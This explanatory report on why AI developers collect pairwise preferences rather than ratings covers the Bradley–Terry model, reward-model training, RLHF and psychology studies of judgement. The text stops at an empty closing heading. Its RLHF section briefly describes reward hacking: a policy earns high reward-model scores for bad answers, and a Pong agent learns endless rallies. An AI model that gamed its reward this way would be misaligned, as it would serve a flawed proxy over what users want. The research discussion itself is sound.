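# Why people are asked to compare rather than score, and how far they can say why they prefer something

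## What is a preference comparison, and how does an AI model learn from it?

A preference comparison is a judgement about which of two options is better. Companies that build AI chatbots collect many of these judgements and train their models on them, because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer to check against. Some of the judgements come from annotators, who are people a company pays or invites to judge AI answers. Others come from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows someone two responses to the same question and asks which they prefer (Cai and Li, 2025, *Users as Annotators*).

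In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in which a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it's basically just physics.

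A developer could ask a person for a rating of each answer, which is a number on a fixed scale, such as 5 out of 5 for A and 2 for B. The developer could instead ask for a choice, where the person says only that A is better. The developer could also ask for a rationale, which is the reason for the choice, such as that A names a mechanism and B doesn't.

A developer can ask for all of these at once. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip company Nvidia had annotators rate two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then say which was better and by how much, and then write down why. Ratings and choices mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.90). But where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and Wang and colleagues conclude that choices pick up distinctions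 too fine for a five-point scale. The figure probably overstates how often they do, because annotators could not declare a tie and the researchers kept the three most similar judgements out of three to five. If annotators chose at random between "slightly better" one way and "slightly better" the other, three of them would all agree a quarter of the time, and in a group of five, at least three would always agree.

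The written reasons tend to be brief, averaging 215 characters in a follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). About half contain words related to correctness, about half contain words related to coherence, and just under a third mention length.

Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps any ratings separate. Even when annotators have said how much better one answer is, developers usually reduce the judgement to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference. The resulting record contains only the prompt, the two answers, and a label for the winner.

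### From choices to scores

The method for turning such records into something like scores is nearly a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. To explain this, Thurstone proposed that the impression a specimen makes varies from occasion to occasion around a most common value, and that each time the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression.

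The inconsistency makes measurement possible. The better of two specimens wins nearly every time if they are far apart in quality, but loses fairly often if they are close. The proportion of wins therefore shows how far apart the typical impressions of the two specimens are, in units of how much the impressions vary. In the simplest version of the law, where impressions of every specimen vary by the same amount and independently of each other, a specimen that wins 69% of the time is about 0.7 units above the other. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Thurstone set it at one of the specimens.

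He first stated the law for one person who judges each pair many times. To pool the judgements of many people who each judge a pair once, he had to assume that their impressions spread out in the same regular way. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. AI developers routinely pool judgements from different people. He also noted that an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, but he ignored this effect for handwriting because he believed it was slight.

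Most AI work uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It replaces Thurstone's bell curve with a similar curve that is easier to calculate. Each option has a latent score, written r, which nobody observes and which the statistician infers from choices. The probability that a person picks A over B is then:

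P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A has a latent score of 1.2 and answer B has a latent score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so people should choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69% of the time. With equal scores the chance would be 50%, and if A's score were 3 higher than B's it would be about 95%.

Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.2 and B 10.4. The difference is still 0.8, so A still wins 69% of the time. However many comparisons people make between the two, their choices can reveal only the difference between the scores, not their absolute level. Two excellent answers can therefore produce the same pattern of choices as two dreadful ones.

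For a chatbot, comparisons leave even more unknown than this example suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, proves that the shift can differ from one prompt to the next. Someone could add 10 to the score of every answer about the sky and subtract 5 from the score of every poem about a goldfish, and the model would still predict the same choices. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is not, by itself, evidence that the first answer is better.

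The differences between scores depend on an assumption about the shape of the noise in people's choices. If everyone always chose A, the best-fitting gap between A and B would be infinite. The gap is finite because people sometimes choose B, and the formula converts that rate of disagreement into a distance. The choices alone give only the order of the options (ordinal information), not how far apart they are (cardinal information). Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation and warns against treating it as a law of nature. Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that people might mostly prefer a second answer to a first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. The model cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each answer a single score.

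### Fitting a reward model and using it

Thurstone had a fixed set of specimens and could score each one. A chatbot writes new text every time, so its developers need scores for answers that nobody has judged yet. To get these scores, they train a reward model on human judgements to predict which answer people will prefer.

The usual starting point is an existing language model. The developers add a small final layer that outputs a single number in place of a prediction of the next word. At first the numbers mean nothing. Training then goes through the collected pairs:

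1. The reward model reads the prompt with the chosen answer and outputs a score, then does the same for the rejected answer.
2. The training program subtracts the second score from the first and puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made.
3. The program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, and adjusts the reward model's internal parameters slightly to make the loss smaller.

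With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for the two answers about the sky, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training also pushes the score difference more than twice as hard in the second case, because the size of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person didn't make. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with score differences as the input. Since one set of parameters produces every score, a judgement about one pair also changes the scores of similar answers, so the method can work with only a few judgements per pair, or even one. Developers typically go through the data once, because further passes tend to make the reward model memorise the pairs it has seen.

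*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for a model called InstructGPT. To save time, OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI also tested how well the reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements they had not been trained on. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements they had been trained on. Both figures are close to 72.6%, the rate at which the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other.

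Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model was trained to imitate them. Contractors then compared answers, and the reward model was trained on their comparisons. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm also penalized the language model for drifting away from the first-stage model, by subtracting from each score. Without such a penalty, the language model can start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores inaccurately, and get high scores for bad answers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers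 to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

The method originated in work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. With 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that would be hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since anyone can slip even when the difference is obvious. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies, because the reward model it was trained on had captured only part of the goal. *Learning to summarize from human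 feedback* (2020) applied the same sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning to summaries of Reddit posts.

The missing absolute level does no harm in RLHF, because the algorithm only chooses between answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two sets of scores lead to the same best language model if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several drafts. In RLHF, though, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the algorithm weighs the score against the drift penalty, so a larger gap between two answers moves the language model further.

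Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under the starting model. It then puts the difference between the two answers' scores into the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

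Learning from preferences is now one part of a longer training process. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, places it between imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference data mainly affects style and subtle qualities that no program can check.

### The two claims behind the practice

Ratings would show how good people think each response is, which choices alone don't, and people's reasons for their choices would make explicit what they value. Developers mostly train models without either. The rest of this report tests two claims that support that decision.

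The first claim is that people can judge an answer better by comparing it than by scoring it, because the other answer gives them something to judge against. This was the main reason Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. They had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". Nine years later, Koriyama and Liang repeated this as a common argument in the field. Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores, but a computer program supplied both, without error, from the known goal of each task. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, and neither was consistently better for the video games. These results are evidence about how easily a reward model learns from each kind of data, but not about which kind people give more reliably.

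This claim is separate from the claim that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert gives the second claim as the reason to collect preference data in the first place. It is very plausible, but it supports asking for ratings just as much as asking for choices.

The second claim is that people cannot always state accurately why they prefer something. The RLHF Book speaks of the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". If that is right, an annotator could write a perfectly sincere rationale that leaves out what actually moved them. (Whether people have a settled preference before anyone asks is a further matter.)

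People might compare more reliably than they score and still be able to explain their choices. A carpenter can tell which of two planks is longer far more reliably than she can guess either length in centimetres, and she can explain exactly that she chose it because it sticks out past the other. People might also be unable to explain their judgments even though they score as reliably as they compare. A music teacher might give a recording the same mark out of ten whenever he hears it, and be no more consistent when choosing between two recordings, yet be unable to say what earns the marks.

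The case for asking people only for a choice, with no score or explanation, depends on two claims. The first is that choices are better data than ratings, and the second is that people can't always explain their preferences accurately. If only the first were true, developers should also ask for reasons, since the reasons would be accurate and would add information that the choices lack. If only the second were true, developers would have grounds to distrust people's explanations but not to prefer choices to ratings, because a rating doesn't require an explanation either.

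## Why might it be easier to compare two things than to score one?

People who say that comparing is easier than scoring may mean that it is quicker, more consistent, or closer to what the person values. These claims are separate, because an annotator who always picked the longer of two answers would be quick and consistent, but her choices would be a poor guide to which answers she finds useful. Psychologists have found several reasons why comparing might be easier, and most of them support only one or two of these claims.

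### People can label only a few levels of one quality

In 1952 the psychologist Irwin Pollack played people one tone at a time, asked them to identify each by number, and then told them the correct number. They made no mistakes when the set had two or three tones and few when it had four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected this result and others like it. He measured in bits how much people's answers revealed about what they had heard. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely tones, two bits between four, and three bits between eight. For pitch, the total levelled off at about 2.5 bits, however many tones Pollack used. Since 2 to the power of 2.5 is a little under six, listeners could sort tones into about six groups without error. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness,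 and the highest was 10 to 15, for the position of a pointer between two marks.

People can hear the differences between tones but struggle to label a tone on its own. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, estimates that over the same range of pitch people can detect about 2,000 separate steps when they hear tones in pairs. Spreading the tones further apart barely helps people label them. Miller points out that someone who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when they are mixed together. People with absolute pitch can label 50 or 60 tones, and Miller admitted he could not explain how. When he listed ways around the limit, he put relative judgement first.

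A five-point scale for helpfulness has about as many levels as people can manage when judging tones. The limit therefore suggests that such ratings will be coarse, though it does not make them wrong. It also suggests that a finer scale would not help much. In one of the pointer experiments, some people could answer with any number from 0 to 100 while others could use only the positions that occurred, and both groups conveyed the same amount of information. Coarse ratings would also help explain why the annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference often preferred one of two answers that they had rated equally helpful.

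The tones in these experiments differed in only one way, whereas chatbot answers differ in many. When Pollack and a colleague varied six properties of a sound and asked listeners to rate each separately, the listeners could tell about 150 kinds of sound apart, although they judged each property less accurately. An annotator who rates accuracy, clarity and tone separately can therefore convey more than one who gives a single overall mark. It would be a mistake to apply the six-category limit for tones to the quality of essays, but noticing that two essays differ is probably still easier than knowing where each belongs on a scale.

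### A score depends on what came before it

Laming explains the limit by arguing that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". In his view, a person who seems to be scoring a single tone is comparing it with the tone before. In a model he proposed in 1984, that comparison has only five possible results: much less, less, equal, more and much more. With so few results to work from, a person cannot use many labels without confusing them.

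In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) developed a fuller model along these lines. It assumes that people keep no lasting memory of how loud each numbered tone is. Instead, they judge the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and combine it with the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just told them. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps louder, they answer 6. Earlier differences also affect how they judge the current one, so the model predicts errors that follow a pattern.

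People's answers err towards the tone they have just heard and away from the tones before that. Every experiment of this kind that Stewart and colleagues knew of showed strong effects of order. Luce and colleagues published one of the most informative in 1982. It used every tone equally often but controlled the sequence. People told neighbouring tones apart best when each tone was at most one step from the one before it, and worst when every jump was at least four steps. If they had been checking each tone against a fixed internal scale, the sequence should have made no difference.

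Psychologists still dispute whether people judge an item only by comparing it with recent ones. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts which answers people give but not how long they take. They had also found that people were more accurate after large jumps, which seems to conflict with the 1982 result. They thought the model could match this finding only if it stopped explaining other results. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, though it underestimates the size. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, then accepted that when items are unevenly spaced, people also need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out. *Relative judgement is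 relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the relative account. The main rival theory is that people match each item to remembered examples. The effects of order are well established, whichever theory is right.

These effects are the best psychological reason to expect comparisons to be more consistent. If annotators score each answer against whatever they read last, two people who read the same answers in different orders are doing slightly different tasks. Showing both of them the same pair gives them the same reference. Laming raises this worry about teachers marking a stack of exam scripts, where nobody can check for the effect because nobody knows the true marks. He also warns that results from tones may not hold for scripts. Comparing does not remove the problem entirely, since Stewart and colleagues note that earlier items also affect people's judgements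 of relative intensity.

People also differ in how they use a scale, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 4 even when they think equally well of the answer. Thurstone observed in *The Measurement of Value* (1954) that people "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives", and recommended asking which of two specimens is better so that nobody has to describe excellence in words. Comparing avoids disagreements caused by differing use of the scale, but people may still disagree because their tastes differ.

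The reference can also move because the thing people are scoring improves. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH, a method for training a program on live praise and criticism from a person. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal, and scripted the dog's behaviour so that it always took the same mediocre route on its final attempt. People tended to reward the dog for this route if it had done worse before, and to punish it if it had done just as well or better.

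MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that such feedback tracks how much better an action is than what the learner usually does, which reinforcement learning researchers call the action's advantage. Suppose the dog's usual move is worth 5 and it tries one worth 7. The advantage is 2. Once the dog makes the better move every time, its usual move is worth 7, so the same move has an advantage of zero. If a program treated praise as a fixed reward, its reward for good behaviour would shrink as it learned, and it might stop the behaviour. COACH avoids this by treating each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

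COACH predates chatbots trained on human preferences, and annotators today mostly judge finished answers, but the same explanation has reappeared for them. In *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies that train audio systems on preferences. They write that people who score clips one at a time are often thought to rate each clip relative to those they have already heard, which would explain why annotators agree more about rankings. They did not test this, and they caution that pairs constructed later from separate ratings tend to give a weaker signal than direct comparisons. If the explanation is right, a 4 that an annotator gave an early, clumsy chatbot may not mean the same as a 4 she gives a year later. Comparing two answers directly would avoid this problem because she judges them against each other.

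None of this shows that a choice reflects what someone values better than a score does. A steadier reference makes judgements repeatable, but people can still make the same mistake each time.

### Some qualities mean little without a reference

Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said what they would pay for each (joint evaluation). The rest saw only one (separate evaluation).

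The essay collection Read the Sequences reports that students who saw only one of two dictionaries offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. The $4 gap among students who saw only one dictionary could easily be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in the gap when students saw both was far too large to be.

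Hsee explains the reversal by how easily people can evaluate each attribute. An attribute is hard to evaluate if someone can know its value and still not know how good that value is. Students who saw only one dictionary had little idea how good its number of entries was, so they went mainly by the cover, since anyone can tell that a torn cover is worse than an intact one. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, so the number of entries now affected their prices too. The order reversed because the extra entries mattered more to them than the tear.

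To test this, Hsee made a hard attribute easier. He asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with less distortion and room for 5 discs, the other with more distortion and room for 20. The distortion figures were 0.003% and 0.01%, which mean nothing to most people. He told some of the students that most players on the market fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

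| Did students know the usual range of distortion? | How they saw the players | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, seeing one player or both made almost no difference. In another experiment with two televisions, Hsee gave unexplained scores for the picture and the warranty, which made both hard to evaluate, and again found no reversal. The reversal appeared when he explained that the warranty score was a number of months.

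The CD player example also shows that information about the range can give people the reference they need, even without a second option. Hsee and colleagues found the same when they asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Without further information, students rated her 5.1 on average if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. When they knew that those were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. A developer who wants better ratings could therefore try showing annotators a very poor answer and a very good one.

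Something similar could easily happen with a chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a drug, and the answer lists four. A reader who is not a pharmacist can see whether the list is tidy, but not whether it covers most of the side effects or hardly any. If a second answer lists nine, she at least knows that the first may have left some out, though she still can't tell whether the extra five are real.

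This mechanism best supports the claim that comparisons come closer to what people value, provided the attribute that is hard to evaluate is also the important one, as the number of entries surely is for anyone who plans to use the dictionary. Hsee (1998) gives a clearer case. People who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. It is hard to think of any way the smaller set would serve a buyer better. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the 1998 experiments closely and describe the replication as mostly successful.

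But the attribute that gains influence in a comparison may be trivial. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that seeing options together can lead people to overestimate how much a difference will matter to them later.

### Similar options make their differences visible

Two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common, which can make them easier to compare. In 1995 the psychologists Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin applied the distinction between alignable and nonalignable differences to choice. If two phones both have a battery and one battery lasts longer, the difference is alignable, because it concerns a feature both phones have. If one phone comes with a stylus and the other has nothing corresponding, the difference is nonalignable. Markman and Medin asked people to choose between video games and explain their choices, and found that people relied more on alignable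 differences in their explanations.

Hsee and colleagues likewise assume that people who see two options together can compare them attribute by attribute. Suppose two sets of instructions for resetting a router differ only in the fourth step. Someone comparing them can ignore the other steps, but someone scoring them on different days has to decide each time how much credit the shared steps deserve, and any change of mind about those steps will show up as a difference between the scores. Alignment is therefore another reason to expect comparisons to be more consistent, and some reason to expect them to be quicker.

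It is less clear that alignment brings people closer to what they value. If two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, a reader will probably notice. But if only one warns against taking it with alcohol, she may give the warning too little weight because the other answer has nothing to compare it with. The benefit of alignment should also shrink as the answers become less alike. For example, a reader can line up few points between a limerick and a sonnet, even if they are on the same subject.

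### Is comparing quicker?

The evidence that comparing is faster than scoring is the weakest. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites five studies in which joint evaluation took more time than separate evaluation. It also cites evidence that people who see options together compare more across attributes and rely less on feeling. That extra thought might well be worth the time.

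Those results do not settle the question for AI developers, because people in joint evaluation often have to rate or price both options, while an annotator making a comparison only has to decide which answer is better. The fair test is whether she can choose between two answers faster than she can score both. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of short clips that took about four seconds each, but did not time anyone scoring the same clips. With two answers of 800 words each, an annotator has to read 1,600 words whether she is choosing or scoring, so she can only save time in the few moments after she finishes reading.

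## Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

Suppose two raters are judging answers A and B. Rater 1 is strict and would give A a 6 and B a 5. Rater 2 is generous and would give A a 9 and B an 8. If rater 1 scores only A and rater 2 scores only B, B wins 8 to 6, although both raters think A is better.

Each score can be treated as the sum of the answer's quality, the rater's offset (how generous that person usually is) and random noise. When one person judges two answers, the same offset applies to both and cancels out of the difference. Two raters who differ only in generosity would therefore choose the same answer in a direct comparison.

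This advantage comes from having one person judge both answers, which doesn't require asking for a choice. If rater 1 scored both answers, subtracting 5 from 6 would also remove the offset. A developer could also have each rater score many answers and subtract that rater's average from each score. Choices are more reliable than these corrections when raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Someone who never goes below 7 and someone who uses the whole scale will disagree about how far apart two answers are, but they can still agree about which is better.

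Even uncorrected scores from different people can be useful. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that a method using scores can beat any method that uses only the rankings they imply, however badly calibrated the raters are. The two raters above show how. Suppose a coin toss decides who scores which answer. Half the time, A gets 6 from rater 1 and B gets 8 from rater 2, so the worse answer leads by 2. The other half, B gets 5 from rater 1 and A gets 9 from rater 2, so the better answer leads by 4. A developer who is more likely to choose the higher-scored answer when its lead is larger will be right more than half the time. Rankings would not help, because each rater has seen only one answer.

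### Less information, but perhaps less noise

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a pair of ratings twice that. Anyone who has both ratings can also see which is higher, so it might seem that ratings must be at least as useful as choices. But this assumes that a choice worked out from two ratings is as accurate as one that a person makes directly. (People's ratings and choices sometimes disagree outright.)

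Direct choices have to be less noisy than scores to estimate the gap between two answers equally well. Suppose that when people score both answers, the difference between the scores varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of s, and that their direct choices follow Thurstone's law, with noise of standard deviation σ. If the two answers are almost equally good, m pairs of scores estimate the gap with a variance of s²/m, while m choices estimate it with a variance of about 1.57σ²/m (the factor is π/2). With equal noise, it would take 157 choices to match 100 pairs of scores. Choices do better if σ is less than about 80% of s.

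Choices become less efficient as the gap in quality between the answers grows. If the gap is twice σ, about 98% of people pick the better answer, and the factor rises from 1.57 to about 7.6. When almost everyone chooses A, their choices show clearly that it is better but give little information about how much better. Those choices are still fine if the developer only needs the order.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

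In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people are less noisy when they compare than when they score. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to either give numbers or compare pairs. In one task, workers either estimated the ages of ten people from photographs or said which person in each pair was older.

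To put both groups on the same footing, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. For five tasks they knew the truth. The other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search for "Internet", had no correct answers, so "error" there means the rate at which workers disagreed with one another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give these results:

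| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
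| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks and was faster in all of them. The advantage was large for circles and piano notes, where people can see or hear a difference that they would struggle to put a number on, but tiny for spelling mistakes, which people have to count either way. Comparing did not give fewer errors for taglines. That task is probably the closest to judging a chatbot's answers, because it involves taste and several qualities at once.

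Shah and colleagues then asked what these error rates imply for someone who wants to estimate the quality of every item. Suppose there are d items and n judgements, spread evenly. Let σ_c be the noise in a score and σ the noise in a comparison. They worked out the average squared error per item for the best possible method in the worst case:

- With scores, it is σ_c² × d/n.
- With comparisons, it lies between b₁ × σ² × d/n and b₂ × σ² × d/n.

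The multipliers b₁ and b₂ depend on the noise in comparisons and on how widely the items vary in quality, but not on the number of items or judgements. Comparisons are certain to give the lower error if b₂σ² < σ_c², and scores are certain to give the lower error if b₁σ² > σ_c². So, once there are enough judgements for the result to apply, collecting more does not change which method has the lower error. A developer can choose between the methods by measuring the noise in each.

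In practice the theorem leaves most cases undecided. With the constants in the 2014 version, b₂ is never less than 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons are more accurate only if scores are at least nine times as noisy. The calculation with 157 choices suggests that the real threshold is far lower, at least for items of similar quality. Shah and colleagues left finding the exact threshold to later work.

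For three of the tasks, they also combined the judgements of five randomly chosen workers, and repeated this 100 times. For spelling, where both methods were about equally noisy, the squared error was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, and for distances 0.168 and 0.330. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

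The result for distances is hard to trust. The scores put 80% of consecutive pairs in the right order, yet the ranking built from them was almost unrelated to the true one (a correlation of 0.085). The 2014 version gave the error for scored distances as 46%, which fits that poor ranking much better than the later error of 20%. The researchers may have revised the results for pairs but not those for the full ranking.

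### Which kind of data makes a better reward model?

Even if people were equally accurate at comparing and scoring, a reward model could learn better from one than the other. When Christiano and colleagues used perfect labels from a program, comparisons worked much better than scores for the simulated robots but not consistently better for the video games. They thought this was because the robots' rewards varied greatly in size, which made the numbers hard to predict. In the games, they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoided this problem.

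Wang and colleagues used human labels from HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators had both rated and compared the same answers. This let them train reward models on each kind of judgement with everything else matched. They trained some models by regression to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, and others on the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. One version of that loss used only which answer was preferred. Another, which they called scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

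They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model puts in the right order, averaged over four categories:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

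Pushing the combined model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them raised the score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters little, as long as training uses all the information in it. Training on the plain choices that most developers use gave the worst results, even though the benchmark tests only whether a model can rank two answers.

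This is good evidence that ratings can be as useful as choices, but not that people can rate answers equally well in isolation. The annotators saw both answers when they gave the ratings, so they could judge each answer against the other. The researchers also cleaned the choices heavily. They kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped about 10% of pairs because even those three were too far apart. Together, these steps raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. They then dropped the pairs where the judgements averaged to no preference. A developer who collected only one choice per pair could not clean the data this way.

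### Tests with people

The most direct way to find out is to have people judge the same material by both methods. Song, Riley and colleagues did this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), with 18 professional translators, eight working from Chinese to English and ten from English to German. The translators judged news translations in three ways: marking and classifying the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, or saying which of two translations was better without marking errors.

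Song and colleagues measured how often translators agreed about which translation was better, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |

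Simply choosing the better of two translations barely improved on marking errors in one translation at a time, though the researchers estimate that it cost about a third less. The clearest gain came from marking errors with both translations in view. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both only 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately, but 68% when they saw them together. People who had missed a mistake in one translation could notice it when they found it in the other.

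All three methods mostly ranked the translation systems in the same order. The translators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) reports on a method that combines scoring with comparison. Annotators mark errors and score each translation, but they can see up to four translations of the same text at once. Showing two translations instead of one reduced the average time per translation, but showing more did not reduce it further. Disagreement was lowest with three. The researchers also found that clearer guidelines, a better tutorial and a colour-coded scale made scores more consistent even when annotators saw only one translation at a time. Some of the unreliability that people attribute to scoring may therefore come from badly designed scales.

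Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, where 51 lawyers judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as redrafting a clause to favour a client. The researchers had told Claude Opus 4.6 to write three answers to each task, each at a different level of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored each one against an expert's list of criteria. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and their scores 54.2%, where chance would be 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a score 4.7 minutes.

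Much of that advantage may come from length, because the answers that were meant to be better were usually longer. To check, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite lower-quality answers to be longer than the better ones they were paired with, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the overall result, the remainder corresponds to choosing the intended answer about 56% of the time, close to the 54% for scores.

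Not all of this is bias, since a legal answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer. But a lawyer who simply picked the longer answer would also have been fast and often right in this experiment. The study also compared choices with scores added up from many separate criteria, and two answers got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. It doesn't show how well the lawyers would have done with a single overall mark out of ten.

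The evidence on speed is mixed too. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a small study in which eight people judged how well captions described images. They agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating, but comparing was not significantly faster. A rating took about ten seconds, and much of that was spent reading the caption. The paper still calls comparisons time-efficient, which its timings don't support. Shah and colleagues' workers saved a lot of time by comparing because they could take in a circle almost instantly but needed a while to put a number on it.

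### Comparing whole groups

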